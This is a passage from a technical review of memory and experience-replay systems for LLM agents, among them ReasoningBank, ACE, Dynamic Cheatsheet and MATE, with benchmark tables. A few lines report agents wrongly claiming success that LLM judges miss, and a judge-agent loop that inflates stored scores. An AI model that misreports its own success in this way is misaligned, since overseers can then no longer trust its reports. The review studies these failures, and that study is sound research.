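For the real agents, the 2026 version compares three language models as judges. AgentDriver solved 36.9 percent of tasks with plain GPT-4o-mini as the judge, less than the 40.1 percent it solved with fixed memory. It solved 40.0 percent with plain GPT-4.1-mini and 47.4 percent with a version fine-tuned on 300 labeled examples, closer to the 51.0 percent it solved with strict selection. But CIC-IoT Agent did worse with the more capable judge, solving 68.8 percent of tasks with plain GPT-4.1-mini and 74.0 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Ida also questions whether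 300 labels for every new kind of task are cheap, especially where it is hard to define a correct answer.

A model judge can also be biased in a consistent direction. Ida notes that outputs followed the examples more closely when a model chose the cases, and speculates that a loop could form in which the judge approves the kind of output it is biased toward, the agent copies it, and the judge approves the copy. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Echo Gap" for a failure that arises when the stored score is a language model's assessment instead of the true result.

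### Cases that look relevant but are poor guides

Some cases cause trouble even though a judge has approved them, a problem Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. In the 2025 version of their paper, the term refers to cases whose input is close to the new task but whose output differs from what the agent then produces. Such a case gives the agent little to follow, so the agent must rely on its own reasoning. The 2026 version describes these cases as "seemingly correct executions" that can have limited or even misleading value.

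Suppose a clinician asks EHRAgent how many patients received a certain drug, and the store contains code that correctly answered how many times nurses gave that drug. The two questions use almost the same words and the same tables, but the new one requires counting each patient once, while the stored code counts every dose. A strict judge would have been right to approve the stored code, but an agent that copied it to answer the new question would overcount the patients.

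A judge can't find such cases by checking each run when it ends, because the run was correct for its own task. The problem appears only when the agent reuses the case on a different task.

### Deleting cases by use and by usefulness

Xiong and colleagues therefore tested rules that delete cases after the agent has had a chance to use them. Periodic deletion removes cases that the agent rarely retrieves. For EHRAgent, it removes any case that the harness has not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. History-based deletion considers how well the agent did when it used a case. It removes case i if the harness has retrieved it more than n times and

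(1 / fᵢ) Σ Φ(m) ≤ β,

where fᵢ is the number of retrievals, Φ(m) is the judge's score for the task in which retrieval m occurred, and β is the lowest acceptable average. With the strict judge, EHRAgent's settings are n = 5 and β = 0.7. If the harness has retrieved a case for six tasks and the agent solved four of them, the average is 0.67 and the case goes. A combined rule deletes a case that meets either condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with strict selection, followed by the final number of cases.

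| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Periodic | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| History-based | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Combined | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Periodic deletion removed 60 to 83 percent of the cases and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, so most of the cases were redundant. History-based deletion removed fewer cases but improved all three agents. On health records, the cases it deleted had matched the new questions about as well as the ones it kept, but the agent's code had resembled the code in the deleted cases much less. This fits the idea that the rule removed misaligned cases. Ida points out that better retrieval might also have avoided these cases, but the study did not test this.

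The same rule lowered success rates when the automatic judge supplied the scores. AgentDriver's rate fell from 37.0 to 34.0 percent and CIC-IoT Agent's from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, because a poor judge also gives low scores to good cases. Even with accurate scores, the average doesn't account for how hard the tasks were. Traj-Bootstrap's Q score has the same weakness.

Deleting a case also leaves behind whatever the agent has already derived from it. In the shop example, removing the first bad count would not remove the second or third. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less direct way for errors to survive deletion in stores that contain strategies, which it calls error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, and the system later draws a new rule with the same fault from the resulting trajectory, even if someone has deleted the original rule. The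 evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this mechanism but does not establish it. The paper's own system keeps trajectories, writes new advice for each task when it predicts that this will help, and discards the advice afterward. This prevents an agent from reusing a faulty rule directly, but the trajectories can still carry the rule's effects.

### Successful runs with outdated actions

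A correct run can also become a bad example when the environment changes. Luo and colleagues note that agents tend to follow successful runs closely, and that even corrected runs can cause errors when the context changes slightly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, studied an extreme example in ALFWorld. (An embodied agent is one that acts in a physical or simulated space.) Their store held 252 successful runs from a version of the software with slightly different commands. For instance, an old run might use "put" where the current version accepts only "move".

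For each of 134 tasks, the system retrieved ten runs. The models were Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

| What the agent read | Average tokens | Solved, 14B (%) | Solved, 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved runs | – | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Full trajectories | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Trajectories cut to about 2,000 tokens | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full trajectories with updated commands | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
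| MATE, the proposed repair | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Only the actions from MATE's cases | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |

For the smaller model, shortening the trajectories recovered hardly any of the loss, while updating 19 of 877 lines recovered all of it. Most of the loss therefore came from the outdated commands rather than the length of the prompt. The success rate of a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, also fell from 78.4 to 59.7 percent when it read the original trajectories.

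MATE edits retrieved runs before the agent's first action, without extra calls to a language model. It removes old instructions, then breaks each run into records of what the agent observed, what it did and what happened next. It replaces an old command only if the command exactly matches an entry in a prepared table, then fits the result into a fixed number of tokens. The observation before each action shows the state in which that action worked, such as a closed fridge, and the agent has to decide whether the same state holds now. But in these tests, the extra observations produced no clear gain over a bare list of actions. Without the command table, the 14B model's success rate fell from 81.3 to 51.5 percent.

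The repair depends on someone knowing which commands have changed, and MATE can't correct an action that is missing from its table. It also helps little when the stored actions are still valid. With newly collected ALFWorld runs, the 14B model solved 79.9 percent of tasks using full trajectories and 76.9 percent using MATE. On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning within a budget and other constraints, the 72B model produced fully acceptable plans for 11.3 percent of requests with full trajectories and 6.4 percent with MATE. Trip constraints span many decisions, and full trajectories preserve more of the connections between those decisions.

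### Scoring how a run succeeded

A label of success or failure treats a direct solution and a lucky, wandering one as equally good examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, instead give each trajectory a loss, where lower is better:

L = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ), with PQ = exp(−ℓ − v − r − e).

Here y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and PQ stands for process quality. The four penalties each lie between 0 and 1. The length penalty ℓ is zero unless the run is longer than average for the same task. The penalty v is the share of invalid actions, and r measures how much of the run repeats the actions just before. The penalty e is 1 − k/n, where k is the step of the first detected error and n is the number of steps, or zero if there is no error. Suppose a successful run of average length takes ten steps, with one invalid action at step 4 and no repetition. Then v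 = 0.1, e = 0.6 and the other penalties are 0, so PQ = exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.50 and the loss is about 0.50. A successful run of the same length with no errors or repetition has a loss of 0.

TQG-Exp uses this loss to choose which trajectories to learn from and to estimate how useful each stored item is. It attempts every training task with and without retrieved experience, and attributes the difference in loss to that experience. Because it compares attempts at the same task, a hard task doesn't make the experience seem less useful, whereas under history-based deletion it does. This method requires extra training runs. The store contains written lessons as well as trajectories, so this is not a test of replay alone.

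With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system solved 96.2 percent of ALFWorld tasks of the kinds it had trained on, compared with 68.6 percent without stored experience. To isolate the effect of the loss, Zhang and colleagues first removed the example trajectories, which left the success rate at 91.4 percent. Replacing the loss with a plain record of success or failure lowered the rate to 78.8 percent. Ranking items by similarity alone raised it to 84.8 percent, so usefulness scores based only on outcomes were worse than no scores. With Qwen3.5-Flash, those scores helped slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model succeeds so often that its successes provide little evidence about which experience helped.

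The four penalties detect clumsy runs better than mistaken ones. In the shop example, the agent that counted only the first page used valid actions, repeated nothing and finished early. Its process quality would be a perfect 1, and only the check on the answer would reveal the mistake.

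## Extracting strategies from successes and failures: ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws strategies from both successful and failed runs. An agent that learns by replay has little use for its failed runs, but a model can read one, work out what went wrong and write a warning. Nobody tells the ReasoningBank agent which runs succeeded, so it has to judge them itself.

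### Reflexion, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory

Reflexion (2023) was an early system that learned from failure. When an attempt fails, the model reads the trajectory and writes a note on what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the input for the next attempt at the same task. Ge, Romeo and colleagues report in *SAMULE* (2025) that Reflexion helped little on the trip-planning benchmark TravelPlanner, because the model could not diagnose complicated failures and its notes were too general to use.

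A Reflexion note comes from a single run and serves a single task. In ExpeL, also from 2023, an agent attempts many training tasks, and a model then extracts insights from those attempts for use on new tasks. Ge and colleagues object that ExpeL depends heavily on successful runs, which are rare when the tasks are hard.

Agent Workflow Memory, or AWM (2024), extracts reusable multi-step workflows from successful runs on websites, according to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026). In the offline version, a model reads a group of successful runs together and writes a library of workflows that stays fixed during testing. In the online version, the library grows as the agent works through the test tasks, so the result depends on the order of the tasks and on how successful runs are identified. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) therefore uses only the offline version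 as a baseline.

### From a run to a lesson

ReasoningBank starts with an empty store, and the tasks arrive one after another. For each task, the system goes through five steps:

1. The harness compares the new task's description with those of past tasks, using the cosine of their embeddings. It takes the lessons from the most similar past task and adds them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task. At each step, it first has to discuss whether it wants to use each lesson.
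3. The same model, now acting as a judge, reads the task, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer. It labels the run a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer.
4. The model writes up to three lessons. If the judge approved the run, the prompt asks why it worked. If not, a different prompt asks what caused the failure and how to prevent it. Both prompts ask for lessons that don't depend on a particular website or query.
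5. The harness appends the lessons to the store. It never merges, rewrites or deletes them.

In the online shop, the run that correctly counted 47 cancelled orders might produce the lesson "set the filters before counting". The run that answered 20 might produce "look for more pages before reporting a total", if the judge noticed the mistake. The memory store also keeps the original trajectories, but the agent reads only the lessons. Ouyang and colleagues kept retrieval and storage this simple so that any improvement would come from the content of the lessons.

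### What the lessons look like

Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a content field containing the advice. *ReasoningBank* (2026), a research summary from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, quotes a navigation strategy that tells the agent to "detect the pagination mode and check all items in the relevant orders", avoid pages that scroll endlessly, and try another method if the first one fails.

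Such advice helped when a user asked for the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. The agent with ReasoningBank opened the full order history and found the earliest order.

Ouyang and colleagues also trace how an item called "User-Specific Information Navigation" develops over many tasks. It starts as an instruction to find the right navigation links. Later versions add a second check of identifiers, then the use of search and filters to make sure the results are complete, and finally a comparison of the results with what the task requires. The harness only appends new items, so the stored ones don't change. Yan and Lee (2026), in *ReasoningBank*, a post on Google's research blog, explain that the agent uses earlier lessons during a run, and the model then writes more advanced ones from that run.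 The navigation item is a single example that the researchers picked by hand, so it doesn't establish how often lessons improve in this way.

### Learning from several runs at one task

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model performs a task, for instance by attempting the task several times and keeping the best answer. Ouyang and colleagues use the other attempts, which are usually discarded, to write better lessons. They call this method memory-aware test-time scaling, or MaTTS.

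In the parallel form, the agent attempts one task k times with the same retrieved lessons. A model then reads all the trajectories together, considers why some succeeded and others failed, and writes at most five lessons for the whole set. In the online shop example, comparing runs that answered 47 with runs that answered 20 would help the model notice the missing pages. A model that read only one failed run would have to notice them without that comparison.

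The sequential form uses a single run. After the agent finishes, the harness repeatedly prompts it to check its work, and the notes from these checks also go into the lessons.

The researchers tested MaTTS with Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. The table shows the percentage solved when a model picks the best of the parallel runs.

| Method | One run | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
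| No memory | 39.0 | 42.2 |
| Lessons from each run separately | 49.7 | 52.4 |
| Lessons from comparing the runs | 49.7 | 55.1 |

One run with lessons did better than the best of five without them. The sequential form reached 54.5 percent with five rounds of checking. The figures for five runs combine two benefits, better lessons and a choice among five answers. To separate them, the researchers also scored one of the five runs, chosen at random, which gave a success rate of 53.0 percent. Better lessons therefore account for about 3.3 of the 5.4 points gained, but producing them required attempting every task five times.

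### How far the lessons generalize across tasks

Comparing several runs of the same task can show which actions separated success from failure, but not whether the lesson applies to other tasks. To find that out, a system would have to compare runs of different tasks, such as counting orders and counting product reviews, and find that paging through the results mattered in both.

ReasoningBank makes no such comparison. It draws an ordinary lesson from one run and a MaTTS lesson from several runs at one task. The lessons sound general because the model is prompted to word them that way, but how widely they apply is a guess. Experience from different tasks combines only when the agent follows an old lesson in a new run and the model then writes another lesson from that run. The released code limits even this. According to the Commonplace project's review of the code, also titled *ReasoningBank*,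 the WebArena version keeps a separate file of lessons for each website, so an agent working on the forum site doesn't read lessons from the shopping site.

SAMULE, built by Ge and colleagues, does compare different tasks. A model first compares each failed run with a reference solution and writes a correction. It then reads all the attempts at a task and adds the kinds of error it finds to a shared list. Finally, it groups runs from different tasks that contain the same kind of error and writes a lesson for each group. New tasks come without reference solutions, so Ge and colleagues fine-tune a smaller model on these lessons to write the notes when the agent is in use. SAMULE therefore generalizes further than ReasoningBank, but it needs training data with reference solutions and an extra round of training.

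### Results on websites and software

The main test compared ReasoningBank with AWM and with Synapse, the replay system described earlier, on 684 WebArena tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last row gives the success rate of one run chosen at random from five.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
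| Synapse | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| AWM | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank with MaTTS | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

ReasoningBank raised success by 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude. AWM raised it by 3.6 and 0.9 points with the two Gemini models and lowered it by 0.9 with Claude. On 684 tasks, a success rate near 45 percent has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so AWM's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude are hard to distinguish from no effect. MaTTS added only 2.4 to 3.0 points, but did so with all three models.

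Ouyang and colleagues also highlight the tasks that span several websites, where ReasoningBank beat the strongest baseline by an average of 4.6 points. There are only 29 of these tasks, so ReasoningBank completed just one more task with each of two models and two more with the third. Mind2Web gives better evidence that the lessons transfer, because it includes 912 tasks from unfamiliar fields. On these, ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps from 31.9 to 36.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while AWM lowered it to 30.1 percent. The agent still completed only 1.6 percent of whole tasks with ReasoningBank, compared with 1.0 percent without memory.

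For software, the researchers used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and other issues in code repositories. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's changes pass the tests.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resolved (%) | Average steps | Gemini 2.5 Pro: resolved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34.2 | 30.3 | 54.0 | 21.1 |
| Synapse | 35.4 | 30.7 | 53.4 | 21.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 38.8 | 27.5 | 57.4 | 19.8 |

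They left AWM out because the agent can type any command it likes, which makes fixed routines hard to extract.

On WebArena, ReasoningBank saved between 0.7 and 1.4 steps per task. On the shopping tasks, the average fell more for successful runs (from 6.8 to 4.7 steps) than for failed ones (from 8.7 to 7.3), which suggests that the agent wasn't simply giving up sooner. In one shopping task, the agent without memory took 29 steps because it could not find the filter for men's products. With a stored lesson about filtering by category, it took 10. Total token use per task still rose by 4.3 percent, because judging the runs and writing the lessons also use tokens.

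### How much the failures contributed

To measure what failures add, Ouyang and colleagues ran the systems on the shopping tasks with lessons from successful runs only, then with lessons from all runs.

| Method | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

The agent without memory solved 39.0 percent, so ReasoningBank gained 7.5 points from successes alone. Adding failures gained another 3.2 points, or six tasks out of 187. Chance alone can produce a difference of this size. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), three identical runs of AWM on one group of WebArena tasks with Gemini 3 Flash had success rates of 43.3, 39.0 and 41.2 percent. The direction of the result is plausible, since only ReasoningBank, of the three systems, has a prompt designed for failures.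 But the experiment is too small to show that failures are a major source of the improvement.

### When the agent misjudges its own runs

The judge's prompt includes advice on catching incomplete work. For example, if a user asked for the most-searched products and the agent never sorted the list by number of searches, the run has probably failed. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only 72.7 percent of the shopping runs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

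Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges with accuracies from 50 to 100 percent by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Perfect labels gave the best results, but success rates were similar for accuracies between 70 and 90 percent. This contrasts with the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, in which an imperfect judge could make storing cases worse than storing none. A likely reason is that a lesson depends less on the run's outcome than a case does. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct count, the model may write an unnecessary warning, which the agent can ignore. A wrong case, however, gives the agent a complete procedure and answer to copy.

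Real judges' errors, however, follow patterns. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that language-model judges systematically miss runs in which an agent wrongly claims success. In the online shop, a judge that always overlooks the line "page 1 of 3" would approve every count of 20, and the model would keep writing lessons that endorse counting the visible rows. A judge with random errors would reject some of those runs, so the store would also receive warnings against the mistake. The simulation is good evidence that ReasoningBank tolerates scattered errors, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge keeps making the same mistake.

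The released code may also mislabel runs. According to the code review of *ReasoningBank*, the ordinary script treats a reward of 1 as success, while the MaTTS script treats a reward of 0 as success. Unless the two scripts define the reward differently, the MaTTS script gives the model the wrong label for every run.

### Did the other systems have the same experience?

All the systems worked through the same tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also gave Synapse and AWM the same retrieval method and append-only store as ReasoningBank, so that only the form of the stored experience would differ. But Synapse and AWM learned only from runs the judge had approved, while ReasoningBank learned from all of its runs. The runs themselves also differed, because each system produced its own and what an agent reads affects what it does. The fairest comparison available is the one above in which every system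 used successes only. In that comparison, ReasoningBank solved 46.5 percent of the shopping tasks and AWM solved 44.4 percent, a difference of four tasks.

The shared settings may have suited ReasoningBank best. By default, the harness retrieves lessons from one past task. When the researchers varied this number on the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 49.7 percent with one past task to 46.0 with two, 45.5 with three and 44.4 with four. They suggest that additional lessons introduce conflicts or noise. The test covered only ReasoningBank, and the other systems might have done better with a different number. It also used tasks that count toward the main results, which may make the default look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

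AWM did better in *CONTRAMEM*, which tested it in a setup closer to its original design. A model read the successful runs together and wrote a fixed library. When GPT-5.5 used this library on three kinds of task from GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, average success rose from 37.5 to 47.5 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from one kind of task, where success rose from 52.5 to 85.0 percent. On another, it fell from 47.5 to 42.5 percent.

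Another weakness of the comparison is that Synapse had to rely on the model judge, so some of its stored examples were probably failures. Traj-Bootstrap, the replay system that did well on ALFWorld, stored only runs that the environment had confirmed as successful. Synapse's small gains are therefore weak evidence against replay in settings with a reliable check.

### Reruns by other researchers

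Other researchers have since tested ReasoningBank. *MemGuard* (2026) reports four sets of results on the same 684 WebArena tasks, and ReasoningBank beat AWM in all of them, by 3.3 to 4.0 percentage points. In the highest-scoring set, ReasoningBank solved 63.1 percent of the tasks and AWM solved 59.5 percent. These results confirm the ranking, but the lead is smaller than the original one for all three models.

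In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain over an agent without memory when they tested on programming tasks. They used GPT-5-mini and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repository issues) | 73.0 | 75.0 |
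| ReplicationBench (scientific code) | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| Average | 58.4 | 60.1 |

The first two benchmarks had 100 tasks each, so the gains there were one task and two tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds also leaves less room for improvement, because memory can't raise the score on a task that the agent would have solved on its second or third try anyway. Kim and colleagues got a higher average, 63.0 percent, with similar lessons drawn from other coding benchmarks.

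Appending every lesson may also stop working as the store grows. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested ReasoningBank on new tasks after it had learned from increasing numbers of earlier ones. ReasoningBank's score first rose and then fell. Merging and rewriting the lessons might help, but repeated rewriting can make them worse.

Stored lessons also have less to add now that models have improved. In *Hippo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved an average of 64.3 percent of tasks on four WebArena sites, more than any model in the original experiments solved overall with ReasoningBank and MaTTS. With eight attempts at each task, it solved 73.6 percent of them at least once. The agent has no successes to learn from on the remaining quarter, so lessons from failures could matter more there than the small test on shopping tasks suggests.

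In experiments with other memory systems, stored experience helped some current models but not others. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the best system nearly doubled GPT-5.5's average progress score, from 0.178 to 0.343, but no system reliably helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. *REM* (2026) tested memory on five coding models. The three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from a document drawn from past runs, while the two stronger ones lost 2.0 to 9.1 points across every form of memory tested. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 percent in one case. Even a document written with knowledge of the correct fix produced the same pattern, so poor retrieval was not the cause. *REM* attributes the losses to notes displacing reasoning that would have led the stronger models to the bug unaided. The study ran each condition only once for most models, so the direction of the effects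 is more reliable than their size.

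## Strategy notes that get worse when rewritten, and the part played by metacognition

ReasoningBank only adds lessons to its store, so duplicates and contradictions can pile up. Other systems consolidate their notes by having a model rewrite them in a shorter or more general form as new runs come in. The model may drop a useful detail or invent a rule that no run supports, and the next rewrite then starts from the damaged notes. In several experiments, agents with notes that had been rewritten many times did worse than agents with no notes.

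### Dynamic Cheatsheet: one document, revised after every task

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a single document of notes to maintain. The model answers task xᵢ with the notes Mᵢ in its context. The same model then acts as a curator and writes the next version of the notes:

ŷᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ), Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The curator has no access to the correct answer, so it has to judge the answer ŷᵢ itself, save what looks useful, and correct or remove notes that look wrong. A second version of the system also retrieves the three most similar earlier tasks with the model's answers, and revises the notes before answering instead of afterward.

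The largest gain was on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10 percent of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19 percent with the system's instructions but no notes, and 99 percent with the second version. Early in the series, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, then reused it from its notes on later puzzles. The gain therefore came more from stored code than from written advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12 to 14 percent. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, however, Claude's accuracy rose from 23 to 50 percent. Smaller models gained little because they found few correct solutions to save and had trouble refining their notes.

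### ACE: small edits to a list

Because the curator rewrites the whole document each time, one bad rewrite can erase everything. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case from a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved without notes. The paper calls this context collapse. It also describes a slower problem, brevity bias, in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt converge on short, generic instructions.

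Their own system, ACE, keeps its notes as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier, a short text, and counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task and marks the items that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and writes lessons from what worked and what failed, revising them up to five times.
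3. The curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected items.

Ordinary code then merges the changes into the list. It appends new items, updates the counters on old ones, and compares embeddings to remove near-duplicates. In the online shop, a lesson about turning pages would add one item and leave the item about filters unchanged.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised average accuracy on AppWorld by up to 17.1 points from a baseline of 42.4 percent, using only feedback from running the agent's code. ACE's developers conclude that models, unlike people, work best with long, detailed notes. IBM's full set of rules likewise helped DeepSeek-V3.2 more than a short summary did. ACE's small edits protect old items from sudden collapse, but the model still has to decide what each new lesson should say.

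### One pass or many updates

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how continued updating affects notes. They used ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet, AWM and CLIN, an earlier system that writes rules about which actions contribute to which results. In the main experiments, the model read the same trajectories all in one pass, in a separate pass for each kind of task, or in batches, updating its notes with each batch.

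On ALFWorld, updating the notes batch by batch led to success rates 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass over the same trajectories. A separate pass for each kind of task worked better than one pass over mixed tasks. When the notes were updated batch by batch, they got worse faster if each batch mixed several kinds of task.

One experiment used puzzles modeled on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a set without notes. It then went through the same puzzles one at a time, with a correct solution to each, and updated its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. (The paper's main text gives this as a fall in accuracy from 100 to 54 percent, but its abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate.)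 When the model wrote notes from all 19 solutions together, its accuracy stayed at or near 100 percent.

The drop from 100 percent probably overstates the damage. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the model averaged 55.8 percent with notes updated puzzle by puzzle and 70.0 percent with notes written in one pass. Either the one-pass notes also lowered its score, or the model was lucky to solve all 19 puzzles the first time.

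A further test on 33 puzzles gives firmer evidence. Without notes, GPT-5.4 had solved each puzzle in at least half of its attempts, averaging 58.5 percent. With notes, the average fell to 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. After the first round, the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. If the notes made no difference, a puzzle with a 50 percent success rate would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten failures in a row.

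More experience made the notes worse on WebShop too. The agent succeeded on 64 percent of 50 new shopping tasks when it used workflows that AWM had drawn from 8 examples, but on 20 percent when the workflows came from 128 examples, the same rate as with no workflows.

### Giving the agent control of its notes

These procedures all specify when the model must update its notes. To test whether agents would do better with more freedom, Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked. The models ran in a general coding harness at the highest reasoning setting. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles solved.

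| Model | Without notes | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models finished below their peak scores, although Claude still finished eight points above its score without notes. Each peak is the best of several measurements, so it is partly luck. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 percent by solving one more puzzle, but it finished five puzzles below its starting score.

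A second testbed gave the agent an alternative to writing notes. The agent had a buffer for solved puzzles with their solutions, and a separate store for strategies. At each step it could retain a solution, delete an entry, or consolidate several solutions into a strategy. The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had to consolidate at every step and could not keep the solutions. In the second, it chose freely. In the third, it could only retain and delete.

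Agents that could choose whether to consolidate soon filled the buffer with solutions and wrote few strategies. Over 400 steps, they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to consolidate. When the solver could read only the strategies, its accuracy fell to about what it was without memory. Agents that could not consolidate did at least as well as those that could choose.

The solutions in the buffer are a better explanation for the gains than the freedom to choose, which probably didn't cause them. In ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4, free choice beat forced consolidation by 49.0 to 43.2 percent when the agent received one puzzle per update, but lost by 39.8 to 47.8 percent with eight and by 55.4 to 59.0 percent with 32.

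### The episodic-only control

If most of the benefit comes from stored solutions, an agent should do well with only its past runs and no strategies. Zhang and colleagues call this an episodic-only store and recommend it as a baseline for any system said to benefit from extracting lessons. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the agent read logs of all the training runs or notes from one of the other systems. One version of ACE also had access to correct answers during training.

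| Benchmark and model | No memory | Logs | ACE | ACE with answers | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 76 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 60 | 68 | 64 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 85 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 56 | 48 | 50 |
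| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 83 | 81 | 81 |

ACE beat the logs twice, both times on AppWorld. With Qwen, it led by three tasks out of 100, and only when it had access to the correct answers. With Claude Haiku, it led by eight, or by four against the best selection of logs. But giving ACE the correct answers lowered its score with Haiku by 14 points, which suggests that its results vary a good deal from one set of notes to another. The AppWorld differences are too small and inconsistent to show that either method is better. On ALFWorld, the logs' advantage is much larger, and it remained when the researchers repeated the tests with the two GPT models four times.

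The trajectories in the logs had already been processed. On AppWorld, for example, a model had first summarized each run in prose. The comparison therefore suggests that notes start to get worse when a model combines lessons from different runs and keeps revising the result. It doesn't show that summarizing is harmful.

### What goes wrong in an update

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the model could see and do during each update. In these tests, GPT-5.4 received one puzzle at a time and had to update its notes every time. Without memory, it solved 38.6 percent of the test puzzles.

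| What the model could do | Solved after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes | 43.2 |
| Add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions instead of notes | 76.6 |

The figures don't fully support the researchers' claim that rewriting is the most damaging part of an update. Banning rewriting gained only 6.8 points by itself, no more than the standard deviation between repeated runs. Hiding the old notes gained another 20 points, so earlier mistakes seem to have influenced later notes even when the model couldn't edit the old ones. With eight puzzles per update, that benefit disappeared, and because the model couldn't see its earlier notes, it wrote so many duplicates that the notes outgrew its context. Deleting notes helped in both settings.

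ACE's small edits do not prevent the decline. In a test of seven memory systems, ACE's score on AppWorld fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. Note length isn't the main cause, since padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3.6 points.

An automatic prompt optimizer recovered part of the loss on the earlier puzzles, raising accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. The agent relied less on its notes under the selected prompt, which instructs the model to work out the rule from the examples first and to treat any strategy "only as a tentative hint".

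### Three causes of bad strategies

Zhang and colleagues trace the faulty notes to three kinds of mistake.

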